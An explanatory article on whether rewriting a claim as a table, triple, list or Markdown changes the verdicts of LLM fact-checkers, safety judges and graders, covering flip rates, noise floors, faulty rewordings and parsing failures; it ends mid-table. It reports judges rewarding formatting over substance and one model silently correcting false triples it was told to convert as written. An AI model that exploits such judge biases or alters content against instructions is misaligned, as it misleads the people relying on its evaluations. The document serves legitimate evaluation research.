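# Whether rewriting a claim into a different format changes an AI verifier's verdict

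## What is an AI verifier, and when is a claim the same in two formats?

An AI verifier is an AI system that reads a claim or an answer and returns a verdict on it. Developers use verifiers to check facts, grade what other models write, and supply rewards when training those models. Most verifiers today are large language models (LLMs), and the same content can reach them as a sentence, a list, a table, a chart or a line of code. Testing whether the format changes the verdict requires a careful definition of "the same content".

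Suppose someone wants to check this invented claim:

> In 2024 the clinic treated 120 patients, excluding emergencies.

The sentence is already a little loose. It leaves open whether the clinic took emergencies and kept them out of the count, or took none at all. Here is the claim as a bullet list:

- Clinic, 2024
- Patients treated: 120
- Emergencies: excluded

Every number survives, but the grammar that tied the exclusion to the count has gone. "Emergencies: excluded" could just as well describe an admissions policy. A triple, which states a fact as subject, relation and object, has room for less:

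`(clinic, treated, 120 patients)`

It has no slot for the date or for the exclusion. A table row has room for both:

| Facility | Year | Patients treated (excl. emergencies) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 2024 | 120 |

Here the exclusion sits in the header, so a program that copies out the row alone will drop it. Last comes a code assertion, a line that halts a program if the statement in it is false:

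```python
assert count_patients(clinic, year=2024, emergencies=False) == 120
```

This version is the most exact about emergencies, which are now plainly a filter on the count. But its meaning also depends on how `count_patients` is written. The function could count a person who came three times as one patient or three, and the assertion doesn't show which.

### When a rewrite keeps the meaning

A rewrite preserves meaning if it is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original. The bare triple does not preserve meaning, because it omits the year and the restriction to appointments. If the clinic treated 120 patients by appointment in 2024 and another 45 as emergencies, the sentence is true, but the triple is false when read as a total. If the clinic treated 120 patients in 2019 and only 90 in 2024, the triple is true of 2019, but the sentence is false. A verifier that returns different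 verdicts on the sentence and the triple may therefore be right both times.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, analyze a claim with the same structure: as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. RefChecker, a fact-checking tool that uses plain triples, splits this claim into three triples. One gives the population, and the other two attach the year and the exclusion to the phrase "France's population of 64.5 million". A verifier that checks the triples one at a time therefore checks the population figure without its date. Liu and colleagues instead use a single base triple with qualifiers attached, such as (time, 2026), which is closer to the meaning of the original sentence.

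Converting triples into sentences can also introduce errors. In *OMNIA* (2026), a study of knowledge graphs (databases made of triples), researchers asked an LLM to turn 500 candidate triples into sentences. With a simple prompt, the model changed the meaning of 38 of them, about 8%. With a longer prompt that included instructions to convert each triple as written, whether or not it was valid, it changed none. This suggests that the model had been correcting false triples. In a test of verifiers, that is about the most serious conversion error possible, because the correct verdict changes when a false triple becomes a true sentence.

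People also disagree about whether two wordings make the same claim. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), four researchers compared 282 scientific claims with versions that an LLM had reworded. They judged 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the original. They broadly agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, but disagreed about which claims had changed. One rewrite turned "46.6% of participants" into "approximately 46.6%", which is true in more circumstances than the original, though many readers would accept it as the same claim.

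### The verifier as a function

In Wu and colleagues' notation, c is the claim, e is the evidence and V(c, e) is the verdict, which in their experiments is either support or refute. One can rewrite the claim as c′ and compare V(c, e) with V(c′, e), or keep the claim fixed, put the evidence into a new format e′, and compare V(c, e) with V(c, e′). V includes the model, the instructions in the prompt and the procedure that extracts a verdict from the reply, so changing any of these gives a different function.

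In the simplest set-up, the verifier gets the clinic claim without e and answers true or false from what it learned in training. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, warn that such systems are likely to pass on biases from their training and cannot justify their verdicts. They add that early fact-checkers that relied on surface patterns in the claim failed to catch well-presented misinformation. Format is also a surface pattern, which is some reason to watch for format effects in this set-up.

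Most fact-checkers receive evidence and usually label the claim supported or refuted. Guo and colleagues prefer those labels to true and false because the system often assumes its evidence is correct. If the clinic's annual report misprints 102 as 120, a claim that gives the figure as 120 is supported but false. Many systems add a third label for evidence that neither supports nor refutes the claim. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses a typical current setup. Each of three small open models receives a scientific claim and five retrieved sentences, with instructions to use only those sentences and to watch for numbers, units and qualifiers. It then answers "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence".

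An LLM judge fits the same notation if c is the answer and e is the question together with any reference solution. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of judging. A judge can grade one answer from 1 to 10, or it can compare two answers and return the better one or a tie. In the second case, the function becomes V(c₁, c₂, e). Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. Single scores can miss small differences, and they may drift when the judge model changes. Both methods remain in use. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise ranking as central to collecting preferences, but uses single scores because its judges mark one student's solution at a time against a rubric.

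If a verifier gives labels, a format effect would appear as a changed verdict, for example from supported to refuted, whereas a verifier that gives scores would show a shift up or down, possibly a small one. A pairwise judge can compare the same answer in two formats directly, but then the order matters. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and swapped their positions, its results were consistent only 65% of the time, so a pairwise test of format has to run both orders.

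### Five things that can change

| What changes | In the clinic example |
|---|---|
| Layout | One line, or the same words broken over three |
| Markup | "120" in plain type, or in bold by means of Markdown asterisks |
| Data structure | A sentence, or a table row |
| Wording | "treated 120 patients", or "saw 120 patients" |
| Answer format | The verifier must reply "true" or "false", or give a score from 0 to 100 |

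Format covers layout, markup and data structure. Wording is the natural comparison, because if replacing "treated" with "saw" changes as many verdicts as replacing a sentence with a table, format has no special effect. In practice, it is hard to change the format without also changing the wording. The bullet list above, for example, dropped a verb.

Format is easiest to separate from meaning when the change is small. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a formal grammar for prompts, in which a format consists of descriptors (such as "Passage"), separators (such as a colon) and the spacing between fields. Two formats are equivalent if they apply the same grammatical rule to the same descriptors and their parts are also equivalent. Equivalent formats can differ only in punctuation, spacing, capitalization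 and numbering style, so they have the same meaning by construction, but there is no such guarantee for a sentence and a triple.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separates format from wording in one experiment. It uses six versions of the judge's prompt that differ in headings or delimiters, and a separate bank of 48 that differ in vocabulary, syntax, clause order or discourse. The answers being judged stay the same throughout. This isolates the effect of the prompt, but a judge unaffected by new headings in its instructions could still be affected by new headings in an answer.

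The answer format is a separate variable, and its effect is large enough to confound an experiment that doesn't control for it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tests four ways of asking for a verdict: after an explanation, in double brackets, in a JSON object (a common notation for structured data) with other text around it, or as JSON alone. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied only the numerical scale, keeping the prompt, answer, criteria and judge fixed. They converted every score to a range from 0 to 100 and compared it with the same judge's score on a scale of 0 to 5. Across twelve alternative scales, 14.2% of scores moved by more than ten points. The share was 16.0% on a scale from 6 to 7 and 81.5% on one from 6.2 to 7.2.

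A verdict can also go missing for mechanical reasons. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's verdicts were lost because the verdict came last and some replies hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching it. Requiring a fixed reply schema brought the share of valid verdicts to at least 99.8% for every judge. An experimenter who compares c with c′ should therefore keep the answer format constant and count the replies that fail to parse.

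### When the verdict ought to stay the same

Changing a claim's typography does not change whether it is true. If a claim c and its reformatted version c′ are true in exactly the same circumstances, the correct verdict is the same for both, so a verifier that answers "supported" to one and "refuted" to the other has made at least one mistake. This test does not require knowing the correct verdict.

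In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this idea to test judges. For most of the biases they study, an LLM modifies an answer or the judge's instructions in a way that should not affect the verdict, and they treat any change in the verdict as a sign of bias. But the modification may not have caused the change, since a model may answer the same input differently on two runs. An unchanged verdict is also little evidence by itself that a verifier is accurate, because one that answers "supported" to every claim would never change its verdict.

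The argument also assumes that the verifier judges only truth, but many judges have a broader task. Zheng and colleagues' default prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. A prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes clarity, defined partly by whether the response is "well-organized and easy to understand". If the clinic publishes forty figures, a table is easier to use than forty sentences, so a judge that scores the table higher for clarity is following its instructions.

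*MDEval* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and measures structure itself. An advanced model improves a response's Markdown while keeping the text mostly the same, and the score depends on how closely the original's formatting tags match the rewrite's. This score agreed with human preferences 84.1% of the time, so people evidently care about structure. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) covers Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. It treats style as part of what people prefer, but estimates its effect separately from that of substance.

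So a judge of quality may prefer the bulleted answer without making an error. The preference becomes an error when the instructions rule it out, as in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, where the criterion forbids rewarding style on its own. The preference is also hard to defend when good formatting outweighs a factual mistake. Other cases are harder to classify because a single overall score combines assessments of accuracy and clarity, and a change in the score does not show which assessment changed.

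### How the question arose

The early work dates from 2023 and 2024 and tested models that are now old. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested AI judges on answers padded with a reworded copy of their own numbered list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. The same year, Sclar and colleagues reported that prompt formatting alone could change LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, although the median spread in their main experiment was 7.5 points.

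In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024), He, Rungta and colleagues tested larger changes by writing the same prompts in plain text, Markdown, YAML (another notation for structured data) and JSON. GPT-3.5-turbo's performance on a code translation task varied by up to 40% depending on the format. They concluded that GPT-4 was steadier, but only some of their results support this. One version of GPT-4 scored 76.2 on a coding test with plain text and 21.95 with JSON.

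Those experiments changed the prompt, whereas Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, changed the answer being judged. They removed a single feature, such as bold type, and asked the judge to choose between the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, while a judge with no preference would choose it about 50% of the time. Feuer and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, concluded that LLM judges give style more weight than factuality and safety. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the bias towards long answers differs between model families, so a fix that works for one provider's models may not work for another's.

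Nearly all of this research concerns preferences or general task accuracy. Wu and colleagues draw on both bodies of work and apply the question to fact-checking, using single claims with a table or figure as evidence. Earlier studies had shown that rewording a scientific paper can raise the review score an LLM gives it. That score combines argument, novelty and presentation, so it is hard to tell what changed it, whereas a test with one claim and fixed evidence varies only the wording.

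## How can a format effect be told from chance or changed meaning?

If an AI verifier labels a sentence supported but the matching table row refuted, the format may have changed the verdict. The model may also have answered differently by chance, the table row may have lost a qualifier, or the program that reads the reply may have failed to find a verdict in it. Each of these can change several verdicts in a hundred, so an experiment on format has to measure them too.

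### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict differs between two versions of the same content. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two formats in how often the verifier is right, so calculating it requires knowing the correct verdicts.

Another measure, signed format bias, applies to pairwise judges. It is the probability that the judge prefers one format minus the probability that it prefers the other, with the content held equal. If a judge picks the bulleted version of an answer in 60% of comparisons, picks the prose version in 30% and calls the rest ties, its bias towards bullets is 0.3.

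An experimenter can also run each version many times and compare how often the verifier gives each verdict. If it accepts a claim in 90% of runs as a sentence and in 60% as a table row, the probability of acceptance has fallen by 0.3. If each version were run only once, the two verdicts would match more often than not.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a fact-checker labels 100 invented claims as supported or refuted, once as sentences and once as table rows:

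| | Correct as table row | Wrong as table row | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct as sentence | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong as sentence | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% in both formats even though 20 verdicts flipped, because ten flips turned a right answer into a wrong one and ten did the opposite. Averaging signed bias can also hide format effects, since a judge that prefers bullets for half the questions and prose for the other half has an average bias of zero.

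The flip rate also counts verdicts as stable when the fact-checker is wrong in both formats, which happened in ten cases. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) deliberately accept this limitation in *JudgeSense*. They gave 25 judges the same items under two differently worded instructions and scored each judge by how often its decisions matched. A judge whose decisions are all wrong but match gets the maximum score of 1.0, so they report accuracy separately.

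McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the claims that the verifier judges correctly in one format but not the other. If b claims are judged correctly only as sentences and c only as table rows, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). In the table above, the 20 flips split evenly, so the statistic is zero. If they had split 18 to 2, accuracy would have fallen from 88% to 72% and the statistic would be 12.8, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test detects a change in accuracy, so a result of zero doesn't show that format had no effect on individual verdicts.

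### Subtracting chance

Suppose a verifier accepts a claim with probability p₁ in one format and p₂ in the other, and that its runs are independent. One run in each format produces a disagreement if the verifier accepts the claim in one and rejects it in the other:

between = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂

Two runs in the same format can disagree as well. The probability is 2p₁(1 − p₁) in one format and 2p₂(1 − p₂) in the other, so the average is:

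within = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the excess disagreement:

between − within = p₁² − 2p₁p₂ + p₂² = (p₁ − p₂)²

If a verifier gives a particular verdict with probability 0.9 in one format and 0.6 in the other, its verdicts differ between formats 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 of the time. Repeated runs in the same format differ 0.18 of the time in the first format and 0.48 in the second, an average of 0.33. Changing the format therefore adds 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 difference between the two probabilities. More than three quarters of the disagreement between formats would have occurred without any change of format.

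Over many claims, the excess is the average of the squared shifts. An excess of 9% could mean that every claim's probability of acceptance moved by 0.3, or that 9% of claims went from certain acceptance to certain rejection and the rest did not change. Telling these cases apart requires running individual claims repeatedly.

The correction also requires repeated runs in both formats. If an experimenter reruns only the 0.9 version, the apparent excess is 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24, which is far too high. If they rerun only the 0.6 version, it is −0.06. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) could have this error. It tests judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions together with a safety policy and return "safe" or "unsafe". To estimate the effect of rewording the policy, the researchers subtracted the disagreement among three reruns of the original wording. Some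 of their estimates are negative, such as −0.8% for GPT-5.6-sol, although sampling error could also explain that.

Subtracting the rate at which a model's verdict changes on an unchanged prompt is an imperfect correction, but it can reverse a comparison between models. In the same experiment, equivalent rewordings flipped about 8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and about 4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. When the prompt was unchanged, GPT-5.4-mini gave different verdicts 6.8% of the time and Claude 0.7%. The excess from rewording was 3.6 percentage points for Claude, which is statistically significant, and 1.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini, which is not.

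Subtracting the disagreement between identical prompts can also hide a format effect. Suppose the probability of a given verdict is 1 in one format and 0 in the other. If extra randomness changes these to 0.75 and 0.25, the excess disagreement between formats falls from 1 to 0.25, even though the more likely verdict still depends on the format. *JudgeSense* contains a likely example. On a task of rating summaries from 1 to 5, one DeepSeek judge gave the same rating 63.0% of the time on identical prompts and 62.8% across two wordings, so rewording appeared to have almost no effect. Llama 3 8B gave the same rating every time on identical prompts and 66.8% of the time across wordings. These figures don't show that the DeepSeek judge is unaffected by wording, because its randomness may be hiding an effect.

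Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret any result where a judge's agreement with itself is below 90%. They set this threshold after a pilot in which a misconfigured setting made a judge so noisy that the format effect vanished. The drawback is that the threshold selects judges by their self-agreement, which is also one of the two numbers subtracted to calculate the loss of agreement. They therefore report the average loss on the summary task both with the threshold (18.1 points) and without it (15.8 points).

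### How high is the noise floor?

The noise floor is the flip rate when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers at Meta measured it for nine frontier models in *Jagged Judges* (2026), using 14 judging tasks covering safety, toxicity, AI-text detection and responses to political prompts. The judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts, averaged over three mechanical tests.

| What changed | Verdicts changed, from the steadiest judge to the least steady |
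|---|---|
| Nothing: ten identical runs | 1.1% to 11.7% |
| A random string of 64 characters in the system prompt, different in each of ten runs | 2.4% to 11.8% |
| The order of two opposing arguments | 1.9% to 6.4% |

Where the model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to 0, so that the model would choose its most likely next token, which should remove most randomness. They also wrapped the random string in a tag instructing the judge to ignore it. For all nine judges, adding the string still changed more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. Converting a sentence into a table also changes many characters that have nothing to do with the claim, so a format effect ought to exceed the effect of irrelevant characters, not only the effect of rerunning the prompt.

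The researchers avoided paraphrases because a paraphrase can subtly change the meaning. The exact wording of a safety policy may determine whether something violates it, so a rewording that would be harmless in a quiz may change a rule. A random string inside a tag marked "ignore" doesn't have this ambiguity, but less obviously meaningless additions do. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and notes about a review committee to their safety policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly from safe to unsafe. They suggest that judges took the notes as a sign of strictness.

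An experimenter can't assume that the 2–9% figure applies to a different task or grading scale. On one safety dataset with two possible verdicts, the random string changed 15.1% of verdicts on average, but on a task about hedging in political answers it changed only 0.1%. The grading scale also affects the figure, because *Jagged Judges* generally counts a change on a five-point scale only if the verdict moves by two points or more. The researchers also chose borderline items for most of their datasets, which probably raised the noise. They did not repeat the mechanical tests on ordinary items, but on an ordinary sample from one dataset, the judges gave way to most kinds of pushback 5 to 13 percentage points less often.

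Noise tends to be concentrated in a minority of items. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time on average, for an overall flip rate of 6.4%. All ten runs had the same winning model overall, so the noise could not be seen from the final ranking alone.

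In some set-ups, verdicts almost never change by chance. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four small open models changed none of their verdicts when given 100 pairs of answers a second time. Swapping the order of the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts. Chance can't explain those changes, since repeating the test without the swap changed nothing.

### When the rewrite changes the claim

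Repeating the test accounts for chance, but it can't show whether the rewrite changed the claim's meaning. If a rewrite has made a true claim false, a good verifier will reject it on every run, and the changed verdict will look like an especially reliable format effect.

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, show that rewording can easily change a claim's meaning even in mathematics, where equivalence has an exact definition. They asked nine models whether statements of theorems were true. The original statements came from Mathlib, a library of theorems that the proof checker Lean has verified. GPT-4o reworded each one in up to eight ways, with instructions to preserve its logical content. Two people checked 15 rewordings that changed the connective, for example from "if and only if" to "exactly when", and found that 7 (47%) were wrong.

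The usual mistake was to turn an "if" statement into an "if and only if" statement. For example, one original claim was that if a number divides both m and n, it also divides m + n. GPT-4o reworded this to say that a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each" part, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. Models that answered "false" were correct, but the benchmark marked them wrong. Removing the seven faulty rewordings cut the failure rate for this class from 22.2% to about 11%, so they accounted for roughly half of the apparent sensitivity to wording. The sample is small, and the two annotators agreed only moderately before discussing the difficult cases. Still, the same error can occur whenever a model does the rewriting, including when it turns triples into sentences.

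Thomas and Thomas also propose an inexpensive check, which treats a rewording as suspect if most models accept the original but fail the reworded version. They used four models to apply it to MathCheck, a published benchmark of reworded mathematics problems, and it flagged 4 of 129 groups (about 3%). GPT-4o had given the expected answer to three of the four faulty versions, and it fell from second place to fourth when the researchers removed them.

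The check can't easily distinguish a faulty rewording from a correct one that every model finds hard. One flagged version replaced 0.5 hours a day with 30 minutes, and all four models multiplied by 30 without converting the unit. Thomas and Thomas count this as a faulty rewording, but one could argue that the models made the mistake. The check also misses errors that don't change the models' answers. When the researchers read 40 MathCheck groups by hand, they found four other faulty rewordings that the automatic check had passed, including one that changed "four times as old as" to "four times more than".

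Rewriting the instructions can also change what an answer means. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense* partly because one instruction had reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge appeared to change its verdict even when its assessment stayed the same. This raised the measured disagreement for every judge.

### What remains after the faulty rewrites are gone

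After removing the suspect rewordings, Thomas and Thomas calculated how often models failed on theorems they had judged correctly in standard form. On the 43 theorems that every model got right, the failure rate ranged from 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A theorem counted as a failure if any of about six rewordings produced a wrong answer, so these rates aren't comparable with a flip rate between two formats. If failures were independent, 41.9% would correspond to about 9% per rewording, but they cluster on particular theorems, so the true rate per rewording is probably somewhat higher.

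Chance explains few of the changed verdicts. Repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 changed almost no verdicts. The researchers then ran each wording eight times at temperature 0.7 to separate rewordings that a model nearly always got wrong from those where its answers varied. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the verdict flipped on at least one rewording for 37.5% of theorems, and 35.4% of theorems had a flip on a rewording that the model nearly always got wrong.

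Rewording also led Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reject true theorems more often than it led them to accept false ones. For each theorem in the main set, the researchers wrote a false version with a subtle flaw and reworded that too. Haiku 4.5 rejected at least one rewording of 39.6% of the true statements it had first accepted, but accepted at least one rewording of only 14.6% of the false statements it had first rejected. Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern at lower rates.

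More capable models flipped their verdicts less often, with a rank correlation of −0.57 between accuracy and flip rate. An abstract of *FormInv* on the ICML website describes the flip rate as "largely orthogonal to accuracy", but the full paper drops this claim and reports that the rate still tracks capability. The full paper is more convincing, although a correlation of that size across so few models is weak evidence either way. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate clearly different from the others, and DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, flipped no less often than most. None of these models is among today's strongest.

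Another of the paper's measures shows why accuracy has to be held constant. The share of theorems that a model got right in every wording ranged from 50% to 82%, a much wider spread than in the models' accuracy. But a model that is right 95% of the time on each of six independent questions will get all six right only 74% of the time. When Thomas and Thomas shuffled each model's errors at random across theorems, differences in accuracy alone produced a spread of 40 points between models, more than the 32 they observed.

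### Replies that nobody can read

A verdict can also appear to change because the reply is unreadable. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, asked two small models to check claims and reply either with a code (A, B or C) or with a full label such as "SUPPORTS". The program accepted only exact matches, and replies were limited to 16 tokens. Each case included two versions of the evidence. On FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims with evidence from Wikipedia text and tables, Llama-3.1-8B gave an invalid response to at least one version in 13.97% of cases with codes and 8.16% with labels.

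If the scoring program counts invalid replies as wrong, a gap like this looks like a difference in judgment. The direction of the gap also varies. On FEVER, a similar dataset without tables, Llama gave slightly more invalid replies with labels than with codes, and on the scientific claims of SciFact it gave many more, at 14.89% against 2.36%. Qwen3-8B almost never gave an invalid reply in either format. Most of Llama's invalid replies had hit the length limit, often because the model had started to explain its answer.

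Chen and Li studied how much a fact-checking score rises when better evidence accompanies the same answers. On FEVEROUS, Llama's gain was 1.16 points larger with labels than with codes. Chen and Li then rescored every reply with a more lenient program that accepted, for example, a clear label followed by an explanation, and the difference fell to 1.04. Parsing accounted for some of the format effect, but apparently not most of it. The remaining difference may still partly reflect parsing failures, because the lenient program couldn't read about three quarters of the invalid code replies.

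How a study counts unreadable replies can change the result by more than the effect being studied. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash had an excess flip rate of 7.6% when they left out unreadable replies to the reworded policy, and 26.6% when they counted each one as a flip. Leaving those replies out assumes that the missing verdicts would have resembled the rest, while counting them all as flips assumes the worst case. Weng and colleagues report both figures, which is more honest than choosing one.

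*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts to two scoring methods: rigid answer matching and scoring by the probabilities of fixed answers. It covers seven models, six benchmarks and twelve prompt templates. When an LLM judge graded the answers instead, performance varied much less between templates. This is a good reason to distrust older results that relied on exact matching, but as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish how consistent the judge itself is.

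### Controls for an experiment on format

- Rerun the unaltered original, with the same model version and settings, to find the noise floor for that verifier on those claims. An irrelevant change, such as a random string, provides a useful second baseline.
- Run the new format repeatedly as well. Two runs in each format are enough to estimate the average excess over many claims, but identifying which claims moved takes more. When Weng and colleagues increased their reruns from three to six, their overall excess flip rates moved by at most 0.8 points.
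- Use the same claims in both formats and analyze them as pairs. The claim is the unit of sampling, since ten runs of one claim are not ten claims. Thomas and Thomas estimate that for a rate near 75%, 50 theorems leave a margin of error of about 12 points and 200 leave about 6.
- Check that the versions are equivalent before looking at the verdicts. Weng and colleagues accepted a rewrite only if three annotators agreed that it preserved six features of the policy, including its scope, exceptions and default rule. Changes of pure layout are easier to check. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, add blank lines, spaces or indentation and leave the text alone, although most of their tests use only ten items, so one changed verdict moves a result by ten points.
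- Include a change that should alter the verdict, to catch a verifier that ignores its input. Dev and colleagues rewrite answers so that the correct label reverses. Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts. Of 516 flips across five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe.
- With the reply format held fixed, report unreadable replies separately for each version of the content.

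A finding of no effect needs its own standard of proof. Chen and Li decided in advance to call the effects small only if every confidence interval lay within two points of zero. For Llama on SciFact, the estimated effect of the answer format was 0.43 points, with an interval from −1.50 to 2.45. Although the interval includes zero, it extends past two points, so they did not call the effect small. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the smallest effect that each of their comparisons could reliably have detected. In 36 of the 87 comparisons they were willing to interpret, the estimate was below that size, and they call those results uninformative.

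## Do lists, markdown and layout change what an AI judge prefers?

An experimenter can test a pairwise judge for format bias by showing it the same answer in two versions, one with headings, bullets and bold type and one in plain paragraphs, and asking which is better. The expected verdict is a tie, since the content is the same. A judge that keeps choosing the bulleted version prefers the format, though whether this is a mistake depends on the judge's instructions and on what readers want.

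### The same answer in Markdown and in prose

Sadman Kabir Soumik ran this test on five judges in *Judging the Judges*. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten in each of five subjects. Each answer came in two versions, one in Markdown (which uses symbols such as asterisks to mark headings, bullets and bold type) and one in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could choose either answer or declare a tie. The table gives the signed format bias, which is +1 if a judge always chose Markdown and −1 if it always chose prose.

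| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Instruction following | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
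| All subjects | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown in all 20 comparisons on mathematics and all 20 on factual questions, but had no net preference in creative writing. Every judge favored Markdown least in creative writing, and GPT-4o favored prose there. These figures are rough, with only ten pairs per subject, but a judge that rewarded Markdown regardless of content would presumably favor it in creative writing too. Soumik suggests that the judges may be responding to a real advantage, since headings and lists help more in a technical answer than in a narrative. The prompt asked only for a verdict with reasons, so judges could consider readability without violating it.

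Showing the pairs in both orders seems to have made a large difference. The Markdown version always came first until Soumik added the reversed pairs in a revision. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, cites an earlier range of 0.76 to 0.92 for the five judges, but the range in the revised paper is 0.10 to 0.76. Other revisions may have contributed to the drop, which is surprising because the judges had almost no position bias (0.04 at most) when the two answers were identical.

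A likely explanation is that a judge can easily call identical answers a tie, but may choose by position when the answers differ and neither is clearly better. GPT-4o's verdicts on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human votes, fit this explanation. It declared 14 ties when shown each pair once. When Soumik showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed, the number rose to 83, though part of the rise is probably due to chance.

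The Markdown and prose versions also differ in wording. Turning a bulleted list into paragraphs usually means adding verbs and connecting words, so the judges may have been responding partly to those changes. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a stricter design to study reward models (models whose scores developers use to train other models). An LLM writes an answer in Markdown and then deletes only the Markdown symbols. The researchers read 50 random pairs and found that the plain versions kept the original information. This design separates markup from wording, but a list without its bullets can read like disconnected fragments, and a judge might reasonably mark it down for that.

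### Do people share the preference?

Soumik argues that the judges' preference is a bias because people don't share it. On 30 of the pairs, Soumik and a volunteer each chose the version they would rather read and use. They saw the two versions in random order, with the formatting displayed as a reader would see it, and chose Markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

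The human rate comes from only two people, one of whom had designed the experiment. They chose Markdown 63% and 50% of the time. Soumik excluded a third participant, who had picked "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. He puts the margin of error at about 13 points, so the human rate could be as high as 70%, which is still below the rates of four judges. But that margin doesn't account for the possibility that two other people would have different tastes.

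A gap between 57% and 97% could also arise without the judge favoring Markdown more than people do. If, for every pair, 57 people in 100 would choose the Markdown version, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would choose Markdown every time. But the judges could have declared a tie, which weakens this explanation. A tie would have been sensible, since the two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as two coin tosses match.

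The judges differed in how often they declared a tie. Llama chose Markdown for 73% of the pairs, prose for 3%, and a tie for the other 24%, so when it did pick a format, it picked Markdown about 96% of the time. GPT-4o chose Markdown for 53%, prose for 40%, and a tie for only 7%.

Public votes suggest that people reward formatting to some extent. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes Compar:IA, a French website similar to Chatbot Arena. Lists had a +16.8% association with votes when analyzed alone, but only +6.6% when the analysis included other formatting features, because answers with lists also tend to have headers and bold type. The adjusted figures were +19.0% for bold and +9.1% for headers.

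Competing answers in an arena also differ in content, so the models that use more bold type may simply write better answers. Soumik's experiment controls for content but has only two human participants. My best reading of the two together is that people mildly prefer formatting, in which case GPT-4o's overall bias would be unremarkable and the Gemini models' bias would seem excessive.

### Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists

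Soumik tested a bias that other researchers already suspected, while a team from Microsoft and Yonsei University looked for biases in the disagreements between LLM judges and people. Their method, HUB-J, described in *Auditing the Judge*, starts with pairs of answers on which judges and people disagreed and automatically extracts features that could explain the judges' choices. The researchers then take pairs on which the judge and people agreed, add one of these features to the input, and count how often the judge reverses its verdict.

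According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the team drew on 1,830 cases of unanimous disagreement from five public datasets and compared five features of presentation:

| Feature | Mean reversal rate |
|---|---|
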